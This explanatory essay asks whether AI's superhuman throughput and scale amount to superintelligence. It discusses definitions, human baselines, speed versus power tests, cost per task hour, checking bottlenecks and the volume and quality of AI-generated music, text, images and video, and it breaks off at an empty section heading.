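# Does superhuman scale make AI superintelligent? Media, factories and large datasets

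## What "superhuman", "throughput" and "superintelligence" mean

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person, but nobody calls it superintelligent. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce media, run production lines and search datasets at rates that no person or team can match, and "superhuman" is a natural word for such rates. But a superintelligence would be an intellect far beyond the human one in nearly everything. Whether an advantage in speed and volume counts toward superintelligence depends on what the two words mean, and writers use both loosely.

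AI in December 2026 has many strengths besides speed and volume. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists AI feats that include rewriting a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs.

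Writers on superintelligence often use the calculator as an example. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that a basic calculator is already superintelligent if the word only means exceeding human intelligence. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the term its usual sense, grouped calculators with chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar better than people do, as superhuman in narrow domains. In the passage, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he says the deeper issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for people across the board. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate systems from level 0 to level 5 and put calculator software at level 0, under "Narrow Non-AI". On performance alone, it would belong at level 5, "Superhuman",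 which is for systems that outperform 100 per cent of humans.

Other writers set a lower bar for "superhuman". *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, allows the word to mean better than most humans, or better than most experts. Calling something superhuman is a comparison, and it needs to specify the group of people, the task, the measure, and the limits on time, money and tools. That group's measured performance is the human baseline. With these details specified, "the calculator is superhuman" is a true but unremarkable claim about long division.

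### Throughput, latency, quality and breadth

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, on a chapter of Bostrom's book, compare intelligence to baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. We can add a fourth way, which is to take on other jobs, such as mending the oven and doing the accounts. Machines can improve in the same four ways.

| Property | What it measures | Example |
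|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Finished work per unit of time, summed over all of a system's copies | A translation service completes a million pages a day |
| Latency (less is better) | Time from the start to the finish of one piece of work | A program answers a legal query in ten seconds |
| Quality | How good a single piece of work is, whatever time it took and however many there are | A chess program finds a stronger move than the world champion |
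| Breadth | The range of different tasks on which a system does well | One model drafts a contract, debugs a program and plans a lesson |

A calculator has very low latency and, within its range, almost perfect quality. A warehouse full of calculators would also have enormous throughput, but it would still lack breadth.

Throughput and latency are the easiest pair to confuse, because "fast" covers both. A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word, and a server usually works on many users' requests at once. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) keeps the rate that one user sees apart from the rate of the whole system. Suppose the server handles a batch of *b* requests together and needs *L* seconds to add one token to each of them. Then

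throughput = *b* / *L* tokens per second,

while any single user receives 1/*L* tokens per second. The paper cites a top speed of about 150 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, on standard Nvidia chips. If a server could hold that pace for a hundred requests at once, it would put out 15,000 tokens per second, and no user would get an answer any sooner. Buying a second server doubles the total and still leaves each user waiting just as long. A car factory that opens another assembly line is in the same position: twice the cars per day, the same number of hours per car.

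Latency also matters. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard before it reaches it, and a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more valuable than one that needs six hours. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples, but it leaves speed off its list of ten cognitive faculties and proposes measuring it alongside them, because response time depends partly on thinking and partly on hardware and network connections. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead makes speed 10 per cent of its overall score, divided equally among ten abilities, one of which is the speed and accuracy of basic arithmetic. Each of its speed tests compares the system with a well-educated adult and can measure either latency or throughput.

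A gain in one property can also lead to a gain in another. An agent that speeds up while the world around it does not has more time to reason before each decision, and its decisions usually improve. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) makes this point and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, although faster hardware does not necessarily bring more intelligence. A chess program on a faster chip, for example, can produce the same move sooner, or take as long as before and produce a better one.

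### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI does well in one domain and is useless outside it. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that no chess program, however clever, could find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its cameras could not submit a legal move. Narrow systems are often very fast. As early as 2005, in a passage Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI as greatly exceeding human speed in many cases and able to manage thousands of variables at once.

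Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a person on most cognitive tasks. According to Burnell and colleagues, two people coined the phrase independently. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take over wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, coined it in 2001. Gubrud's definition included speed, but most later ones focus on what a system can do and over how wide a range.

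The idea of a machine beyond that level is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Vinge, *Technological Singularity*, 1993). Those activities include designing machines, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

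Good did not think that speed alone would make a machine ultraintelligent. In a remark quoted on organism.earth, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. He expected computer pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a vast number of things in parallel.

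Most writers now start from Bostrom's definition, in which a superintelligence is an intellect whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". Wilks (2019), lecturing on a similar wording of Bostrom's, explained that the definition needs to cover many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. A machine only slightly better than people at everything would also fall short, because a superintelligence must "greatly" exceed them. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, according to whether the advantage comes from speed, from numbers or from better thinking. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set a higher bar by comparing the machine with large groups of experts.

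An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with little or no human help. For example, it might read a program's files, change some of them, run the program, read the error message and try again. Such a system consists of a model plus instructions, tools and sometimes other models it can call on, so Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. They concede that this is awkward, because the intelligence that testers attribute to the model then depends on the rest of the system, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

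A checker is whatever sorts good outputs from bad. For software it may be a suite of tests, for a new drug an experiment, and for an advertising slogan a person with some taste. Mathematics has an unusually strict checker in Lean, a computer language for proofs that was used in work on the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean confirms that each step follows logically from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. That is a much harder test than asking a second language model whether the argument looks convincing. Checkers affect throughput as well as quality, because throughput counts finished work. If a system writes ten thousand drafts in an hour but sorting them takes a month, the sorting limits its throughput.

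### Why digital systems gain so much from scale

AI systems gain far more from extra computing power than a calculator does, since a calculator with a thousand times the power is still a calculator. Genewein and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an AI system is code and data, so any sufficiently powerful computer can run it, at any speed and in any number of copies. They list six advantages over biological intelligence that grow with computing power.

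That power is growing quickly. By their estimates, the hardware performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough in principle to run ten billion copies for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Each factor is uncertain and the trend may well break, but even a much slower rise would leave the six advantages considerably larger than they are now.

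The first is the speed of input and output. A language model can take in several books in seconds, while a person needs days to read one. A user can give it an entire archive and a question, and get the answer before a human assistant would have finished the first folder. With suitable sensors and motors, a model can handle signals from a factory floor just as quickly.

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's 2014 comparison of processing speeds, in which neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore involve at most a hundred or so operations in sequence. The ratio is a poor measure of thinking speed, since one chip cycle and one neuron firing are not equal amounts of thought, and Bostrom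 granted that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers at the time. The practical gain is that an operator can use extra hardware to run one chain of reasoning faster or to run many side by side, which Genewein and colleagues regard as a major advantage even if returns diminish.

Memory is the third advantage. Bostrom's text says people can hold about four or five chunks of information in mind at once. A machine's working memory can be far larger, and today's models have also memorised large parts of the internet. A model can hold a long contract and all its annexes in working memory together, so it can relate a clause on page 3 to an exception on page 212. Bostrom warned against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, and the warning still holds, because a system can store a fact and still fail to use it when it is relevant.

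Independence from particular hardware has practical uses. When a faster or more economical chip comes out, the operator can move the system onto it and the same "mind" runs better, whereas a human mind can't move to a newer brain. Parts of one system can also run on different kinds of machine in different places, and the system can keep running if any one computer fails.

Exact copying contributes most directly to throughput. Raising and training a human specialist takes decades, and the process must be repeated for the next one. A copy of an AI system includes its memory as well as its code, so one system that has learned a job can become ten thousand that can do it, if there is enough hardware to run them. The operator can start copies when demand rises, halt them when it falls, and resume them later from the same point.

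The sixth advantage is shared experience, which means that other copies can use what one copy learns. Developers can store the record of one copy's work and train others on it. Identical copies can also pool the numerical adjustments by which a neural network learns. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of someone else's choices may not be enough to learn tasks that involve making decisions.

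Genewein and colleagues also mention disadvantages of digital computation. The brain relies heavily on analogue computation, which could in principle need less energy. They also report N. Lawrence's argument that slow communication benefits humans, because people who can take in and give out so little at a time have to build deep internal models of the world and of each other. A machine without this bottleneck may never need to form those abstractions. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of them anyway, but Genewein and colleagues think it is still unclear whether it gives them enough.

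## Choosing which people to compare the machine with, and on what terms

A translation service that finishes a million pages a day is superhuman compared with one translator. But if a translator manages ten pages a day, a hundred thousand translators would match it. Before calling a system superhuman, someone has to choose which people to compare it with, what both sides get in equal amounts, and which outputs count, and each choice can change the verdict.

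### A median adult, an expert or a team

Burnell and colleagues propose a human baseline based on a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability and the knowledge people usually gain by adulthood and through schooling. This sample suits general abilities, such as remembering a list or following an argument, but it sets a very low standard for specialised work. The median adult can't write a computer program, so even a poor coding system would count as superhuman.

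In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo prefers to compare AI with experts. He argues that laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that it is unclear what beating "most humans" at coding or chess would mean. But "better than the experts" is ambiguous too. It can mean better than any one person across many fields, or better than the best person in each field. Ngo distinguished the two when he predicted that AI would soon write better business plans than any individual. He expected the AI's plans to be better on average across all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, but he did not claim that they would beat the best specialist's plans in every industry.

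Teams do much of the world's serious work, so it is natural to compare a system of many copies with a team. But few experimenters can afford to hire one, and a badly organised team may do worse than its best member would alone. Comparing many copies with one unaided person is cheaper, but it doesn't separate how good each copy is from how many copies there are. Researchers should compare one copy with one person on the same job if they are interested in quality, and all the copies with the people the same money would hire if they are interested in the economic effect.

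Those people would have their usual software, since we judge accountants, for example, on the work they do with it. For many jobs, that software now includes AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build useful AI agents for a simulated business user. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and permission to use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. The automated agent ran on the same model. It trailed the stronger person on most tasks, and on three of them it did no better than either person, although neither side was consistently ahead. Two people are too few to represent programmers in general, but because both sides had the same model, the result gives some idea of what a person still added to it. An employer whose staff already work with AI needs this kind of baseline, but an unaided person is a better comparison for judging whether a machine out-thinks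 people.

### When the human score is wrong

The quality of a baseline also depends on how it was measured. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that language models had overtaken people at understanding text. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. But the people had often answered far fewer questions than the machines. On one yes-or-no task they answered 100, about 3 per cent of the full test. For another task, researchers paid online workers an average of $3.60 an hour, which may explain part of the gap between human and machine scores.

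The answer keys also had errors. One passage explained that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gave "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad, so a careful reader would lose a mark. A system trained on similar data can learn accidental patterns that predict even the wrong answers, so such errors can lower people's scores more than machines' scores.

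The models in that study are long obsolete, but the faults persist. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small samples recruited for convenience, people and models taking different tests, and results without error margins. The people recruited this way are often graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how much time and pay participants received, and how the human test differed from the machine's. Without these details, readers have little reason to trust a claim of superhuman performance.

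AI's progress can also make human baselines less reliable. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a website of mathematical programming puzzles and took the five fastest solvers of each puzzle as the human baseline. These solvers are a skewed sample, and some may have had AI help, since the puzzles appeared between May 2025 and April 2026, when AI tools were widely available.

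The other problem is that the tasks have become too long to time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a software task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because the test had too few long tasks, and the model could also do nearly all of its tasks.

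### Equal time, equal money or equal quality

Giving people and the machine equal time is easy to arrange and makes sense when there is a real deadline, but it favours whichever side starts faster. That is usually the machine, because it reads so quickly. Giving them equal money is closer to what an employer cares about, but the result depends on whose wages the experimenter uses and goes out of date when the price of computing changes. The remaining option is to fix a standard of quality and measure how long each side takes to reach it. This works well for throughput and latency, but gives no measurement for a side that never reaches the standard.

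METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a fixed standard to compare how well people worked with two AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make an AI training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The figure counts only human hours, so a method that saved an hour of someone's time by using a great deal of computing would score just as well as one that saved an hour with little.

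### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists began trying to separate speed from ability about a century ago. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* defines a pure speed test as one with easy questions, more of them than most people can finish, scored by the number completed. It defines a pure power test as one where everyone has enough time and the score depends on whether the answers are right. According to the paper, most real tests are a mixture. Two hundred single-digit sums in three minutes would be a speed test. Ten olympiad problems of rising difficulty, with a week to solve them, would be close to a power test.

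Speed became a bigger part of intelligence testing with group tests such as the US Army's Alpha and Beta in the 1910s. According to *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, this was arguably more for efficiency than for theoretical reasons. In his 1920s book *The Measurement of Intelligence*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike complained that an Army Alpha score combined, in unknown proportions, how hard a task a person could do, how many tasks of equal difficulty they could do, and how quickly they could do them. He expected general agreement that people who can do harder tasks are more intelligent, other things being equal. He was less sure that doing more tasks of the same difficulty shows more intelligence, and he reported "decided objections" to giving speed much weight.

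Thorndike's remedy was to measure the three separately. To measure a task's difficulty, the tester should allow enough time that adding more would not increase the number of people who succeed. Otherwise a task could seem hard only because it was long. He also refused to assume that ten tasks of difficulty 20 require as much intellect as one task of difficulty 200. Likewise, ten thousand easy jobs done by copies of an AI may not require as much intellect as one very hard job.

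Thurstone (1937), in *Ability, Motivation, and Speed*, turned the idea of a power test into a definition. A person's ability is the difficulty *E* for which

P(completes a task of difficulty *E*, given infinite time) = 1/2.

In Thurstone's account, motivation affects how fast someone works but not how hard a task they can manage. METR's time horizon also uses the point of 50% success, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

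Early studies disagreed about whether fast workers also solve harder problems, to judge by the summaries in Donlon's (1980) *An Annotated Bibliography of Studies of Test Speededness*. In 1925 Hunsicker found a moderately high correlation between 163 students' rate of work and the level of difficulty they could reach. In 1932 DuBois gave 233 college students tests of speed and tests of difficulty, and found a common factor behind the speed tests that had little influence on the others. Thorndike thought that people who can do harder things usually do the easy ones faster. A test that rewards speed a little can therefore still be a fair guide to ability.

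This shortcut fails with machines. A calculator would get a perfect score on the two hundred sums and zero on the olympiad problems. So a very high score on a speed test is weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person, and a claim about a machine's ability needs a separate power test.

Time limits can also change who wins. People usually become less accurate when they work faster, and some lose more accuracy than others. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, therefore argue that a test always measures ability at a particular speed. In their example, the ranking of three fictional test-takers changes as the required speed rises.

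### Experiments that change the time or money allowed

People and AI agents have also changed places when the time limit changed. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, consists of seven engineering problems from machine-learning research, with automatic scoring and the same time limits for agents and human experts. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on AI research tasks of this sort, agents of that period beat the experts when time was short and lost to them when it was long. Depending on the time limit, a reporter could accurately have written either "AI beats researchers" or "researchers beat AI" about the same agents and experts.

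Later tests with long time limits mostly favoured people, though the models in them are no longer the newest. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also covers PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. On a matched subset of the test in early 2025, the best agent scored 27 per cent and people scored 41 per cent. In a six-day study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers on open problems. It did a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made substantive progress, and experts rejected both. A rerun of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

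A bigger budget would probably not have saved such projects. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents stopped with more than half of their money unspent, although the experimenters had encouraged them to use it. When AI reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same unpromising direction. Giving both sides an equal budget is fair only if both can use it. These failures come from only a handful of projects, so they don't show how agents would do on all long problems.

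Elsewhere, extra time made a large difference. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write training tasks for other models. With 45 minutes per task, an agent running on the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 on average; with 180 minutes it scored 0.541. Its relative strengths changed as well:

| Area of the test | Score with 45 minutes | Score with 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 0.31 | 0.56 |
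| Terminal-Bench | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.18 | 0.62 |

Someone who saw only the 45-minute scores would have concluded that the agent was best at automation and nearly useless on Terminal-Bench. A low score after a short trial may mean that a system can't do the job, or only that it needed more time.

### What an hour of work costs

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked at money instead of time. In this essay of 22 December 2025 he took a METR chart that showed how the length of task a model can do grows with spending. Suppose that an agent with *c* dollars to spend on a task succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person *h*(*c*) hours. Its hourly cost is then

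*c* / *h*(*c*) dollars per human hour of work.

At first, each extra 1 per cent of spending lengthens the task the agent can complete by more than 1 per cent, so the hourly cost falls. The hourly cost is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where 1 per cent more money buys exactly 1 per cent more length. After that the returns shrink, and at Ord's saturation point the agent needs 10 per cent more money to gain 1 per cent in length. For human engineers the line on the chart is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

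| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | About $120 | About $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

By these figures, an engineer cost $180 for a 1.5-hour task, while o3 cost about $525 per attempt and failed half the time. On short tasks, Grok 4 was 300 times cheaper than a person. So the claim that AI does software work "at a fraction of the cost" could be true or false for the same model, depending on the length of the job.

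The human line is straight largely because METR measures task length in human working time, so people's returns would be unlikely to flatten on this chart. Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models (GPT-5 and o3) were rough estimates and several times too high. The dollar amounts are less well established than the flattening of the agents' curves. He also had data on only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier.

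*METR introduces a new metric*, in The Decoder, describes a newer comparison that METR made in 2026. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out that people put in roughly 16 hours for each further 1 per cent of speed. At $150 an hour that comes to about $2,500, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Six AI models then started from an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions. Most of the human hours had gone into ideas that failed, so a fair comparison also has to include what the AI models spent on failed ideas.

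### Writing the time and the number of people into the definition

Ngo proposed a notation that makes two of these choices explicit. A "*t*-AGI" is a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A 1-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI can sit exams, write short articles and do most individual tasks in office jobs, and a 1-month AGI can found a company or make new scientific discoveries. In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and were close to being 1-minute AGIs.

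Ngo confirmed in a discussion below the essay that the time limit applies only to the people, and that the AI can take any amount of time. He also left aside how much computing the machine uses, reasoning that once a system can do a task at all, it will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. Calling a system a *t*-AGI is therefore a claim about the quality and breadth of its work. A machine that took a week over every one-hour task could still qualify, while a very fast machine that gave mediocre answers would not.

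To cover superhuman performance, Ngo added the number of people. A "(*t*, *n*)-AGI" beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*, and by superintelligence he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. With the second number, anyone who makes a claim must say how large a group the system would beat, which addresses the case of the fleet and the lone translator. What it takes to beat a larger group depends on the work. Beating a thousand translators takes throughput, because they can translate a thousand times as many pages as one. But a thousand mathematicians will not prove a theorem a thousand times sooner than one, and a system may need better ideas to beat them.

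One commenter objected that an expert's one-second answer can rest on much longer preparation. A leading string theorist can answer instantly by drawing on years of private thinking, and an engineer who has spent two months on an unusual laser sensor can say at once what a weaker laser would do to it. Ngo replied that learning about the sensor is a month-long task, which calls for a 1-month AGI, and that it is unfair to quiz a machine on the one thing an expert has been studying. This is reasonable, but it makes *t* depend on where the task starts. Another commenter pointed out that some human achievements, such as becoming a surgeon, take longer than a year. Ngo had already suggested that people can almost always break longer projects into parts. In mathematics, though, finding the right parts is often the main difficulty.

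### Counting only what passes a check

It is simplest to count everything that a machine produces, and that is fair where nearly all of it is usable, as with a calculator's sums. Where much of the output is bad, the total can mislead by a large factor, because someone has to find the good items. Suppose that a machine makes *N* items, a share *a* of them is acceptable, and a checker spends *s* hours on each. The checker accepts *aN* items in *sN* hours, so

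accepted outputs per hour of checking = *aN* / *sN* = *a* / *s*,

or the acceptance rate divided by the checking time per item.

Suppose an image generator makes 1,000 images an hour, of which 2 per cent are usable, and an art editor needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The editor would take about 8.3 hours to find the 20 usable images in an hour's output, or 2.4 usable images per hour of checking. An illustrator who finished three usable pictures an hour would give the editor more per hour than the machine does.

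The number of items *N* cancels out of the formula. A generator ten times as fast would yield 200 usable images and 83 hours of checking, which is still 2.4 an hour. More production helps only if there are more checkers, and the original machine would already keep more than eight editors busy full time. A higher acceptance rate or faster checks would also help. If a program threw out 900 of the 1,000 images before the editor saw them, and lost 5 of the 20 good ones in the process, the editor would find 15 usable images in 50 minutes, or 18 an hour. Where a computer can do all the checking, as Lean does for formal proofs, human checking time almost disappears and usable output rises in step with the machine's speed.

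How a machine compares with people depends on how their work is checked and at what stage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' results drop substantially when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In studies that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises, reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. When experts carried the ideas out, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects.

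*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to its tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include some that no program can score. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. At an acceptance rate of zero, producing more designs would not have increased the number accepted.

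## Judging the case of generated media

Most people have encountered AI's advantage of scale in articles, pictures, songs and video clips that take seconds or minutes to make. Judging this case requires measuring quantity, quality and reach separately, because a system can produce an enormous amount of good or bad media and still reach almost nobody.

### How much the systems produce

Since early 2025, the French music-streaming service Deezer has checked the music it receives for signatures that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in their output. It now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all deliveries (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). In the spring the share was about 44 per cent (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). If a track lasts three minutes, one day's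 AI deliveries would take six months to play without a break. The count excludes songs that a musician wrote with some help from AI.

Estimates for written text vary more, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Graphite, a marketing firm, sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran three AI detectors on them. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that 49.9 per cent of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated, a share that has hardly changed since early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of articles published before ChatGPT's release and, on average, missed fewer than 2 per cent of the articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had then rewritten.

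Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from among all pages, old and new, in every language. After correcting for the errors of two detectors, they estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. Since early 2025 that share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year, faster than before. This is compatible with Graphite's flat line, because if half of all new articles are AI-generated, the share among all pages will keep rising for years as new pages are added.

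The Pew Research Center got a much lower figure from the same archive, using one of the same detectors. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The most likely reason for the gap is that Pew counted only the pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also allowed for lightly edited pages and for those the detectors missed. Pew's restriction to English pages can't explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Even the higher estimate is far below the forecast in a 2022 Europol report that 90 per cent of online content would be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

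The only totals for images come from the companies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports more than 3 billion images a week, or about 5,000 a second. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in his *I/O 2026* speech in May that people had made more than 50 billion images with the company's Nano Banana models.

Researchers have independently measured a small part of the video market. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) crawled the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video app, for 54 days shortly before OpenAI closed it. They recorded 3.3 million videos, a rate of 22 million a year. A counter on the homepage of another service, HeyGen, implied 111 million more a year. Adding the counts that six other providers publish brought the total to about 6.2 billion a year, but about 3.8 billion of those depend on the figure for one service, Grok Imagine.

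In Coignion and colleagues' central estimate, generating 7.16 billion videos in 2026 takes about 72,600 AI chips, including those that companies use for training. That is roughly 270 videos per chip per day, or about one every five minutes. A film crew would need far longer to make a ten-second clip, but most of the throughput comes from running so many chips at once.

AI is superhuman in volume compared with one band or one columnist, producing far more than either could. The Deezer and Graphite figures allow a much stricter comparison, with everyone who releases music on Deezer or publishes English articles on the web, and AI roughly matches their combined output. The image and video totals are harder to interpret because they include everything that users generated and threw away, and the amount of usable output depends on how much passes a check.

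### How one piece compares with human work

Blind tests suggest that untrained viewers can barely tell the best AI video from real footage, at least in short clips. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Half the clips were real, though the participants did not know the proportion. Overall they were right 60 per cent of the time, but the results varied with how the designers had made the clip:

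| Type of clip | Share of judgements that called it AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Still picture that a model set in motion | 79% |
| Real footage that a model extended beyond its frame | 51% wrong, 49% right |
| Clip that Google's Veo 3 made from a text description | 43% |
| Real footage | 36% |

Viewers called Veo 3's clips AI-generated only slightly more often than real ones. They recognised only about 48 per cent of the real nature scenes as real. The clips lasted 8 to 12 seconds, and the designers had made several candidates for each AI clip and kept the best. The result therefore applies to selected clips, and a random AI clip from a public feed might be much easier to spot.

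*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) later tested 20 reviewers on footage of crises, where mistakes matter more. They could label each video real, generated or uncertain. They labelled AI videos as generated in 60.3 per cent of judgements. The figure was 68.6 per cent for open-source generators, but 45.1 per cent for Kling and 40.7 per cent for Seedance 2.0, two commercial systems. They also mislabelled real videos as generated in 22.8 per cent of judgements. Twenty reviewers is a small group, but the low detection rates for the strongest generators agree with those for Veo 3.

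In music the largest test is a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for Deezer, which gave 9,000 people in eight countries two AI songs and one human song. Wendel reports that 97 per cent of them couldn't tell the difference. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, someone tossing a coin would pass one time in eight, or 12.5 per cent. A pass rate of 3 per cent would then mean that the AI songs had misled people, or that many had declined to guess. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners tried to pick out the AI song from a pair, and they did no better than guessing when the pairs were randomly matched. The human songs came from independent artists on the website Jamendo, so the AI songs were compared with the work of ordinary working musicians, not the writers of famous hits.

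These tests also can't show that a machine's work is better than a person's, because the best possible result is to pass for human. That requires asking people which piece they prefer. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They asked writers with graduate training in creative writing, and several AI models, for short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors, and 159 readers compared the results blind. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked from ordinary prompts, but they preferred the AI's after the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. The AI did beat trained writers, though at imitation and in passages of at most 450 words.

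A reader who judges only the prose in a blind test would also have little chance of noticing some important faults, such as made-up quotations. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 audit of 186,000 newspaper articles, found that about 9 per cent were partly or wholly AI-generated. The articles its detector flagged were 8.2 times more likely than the others to contain invented claims. Some of that gap may reflect differences between newspapers, because AI use was more common at small local outlets, which probably have fewer people to check facts.

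### Whether the pieces are too much alike

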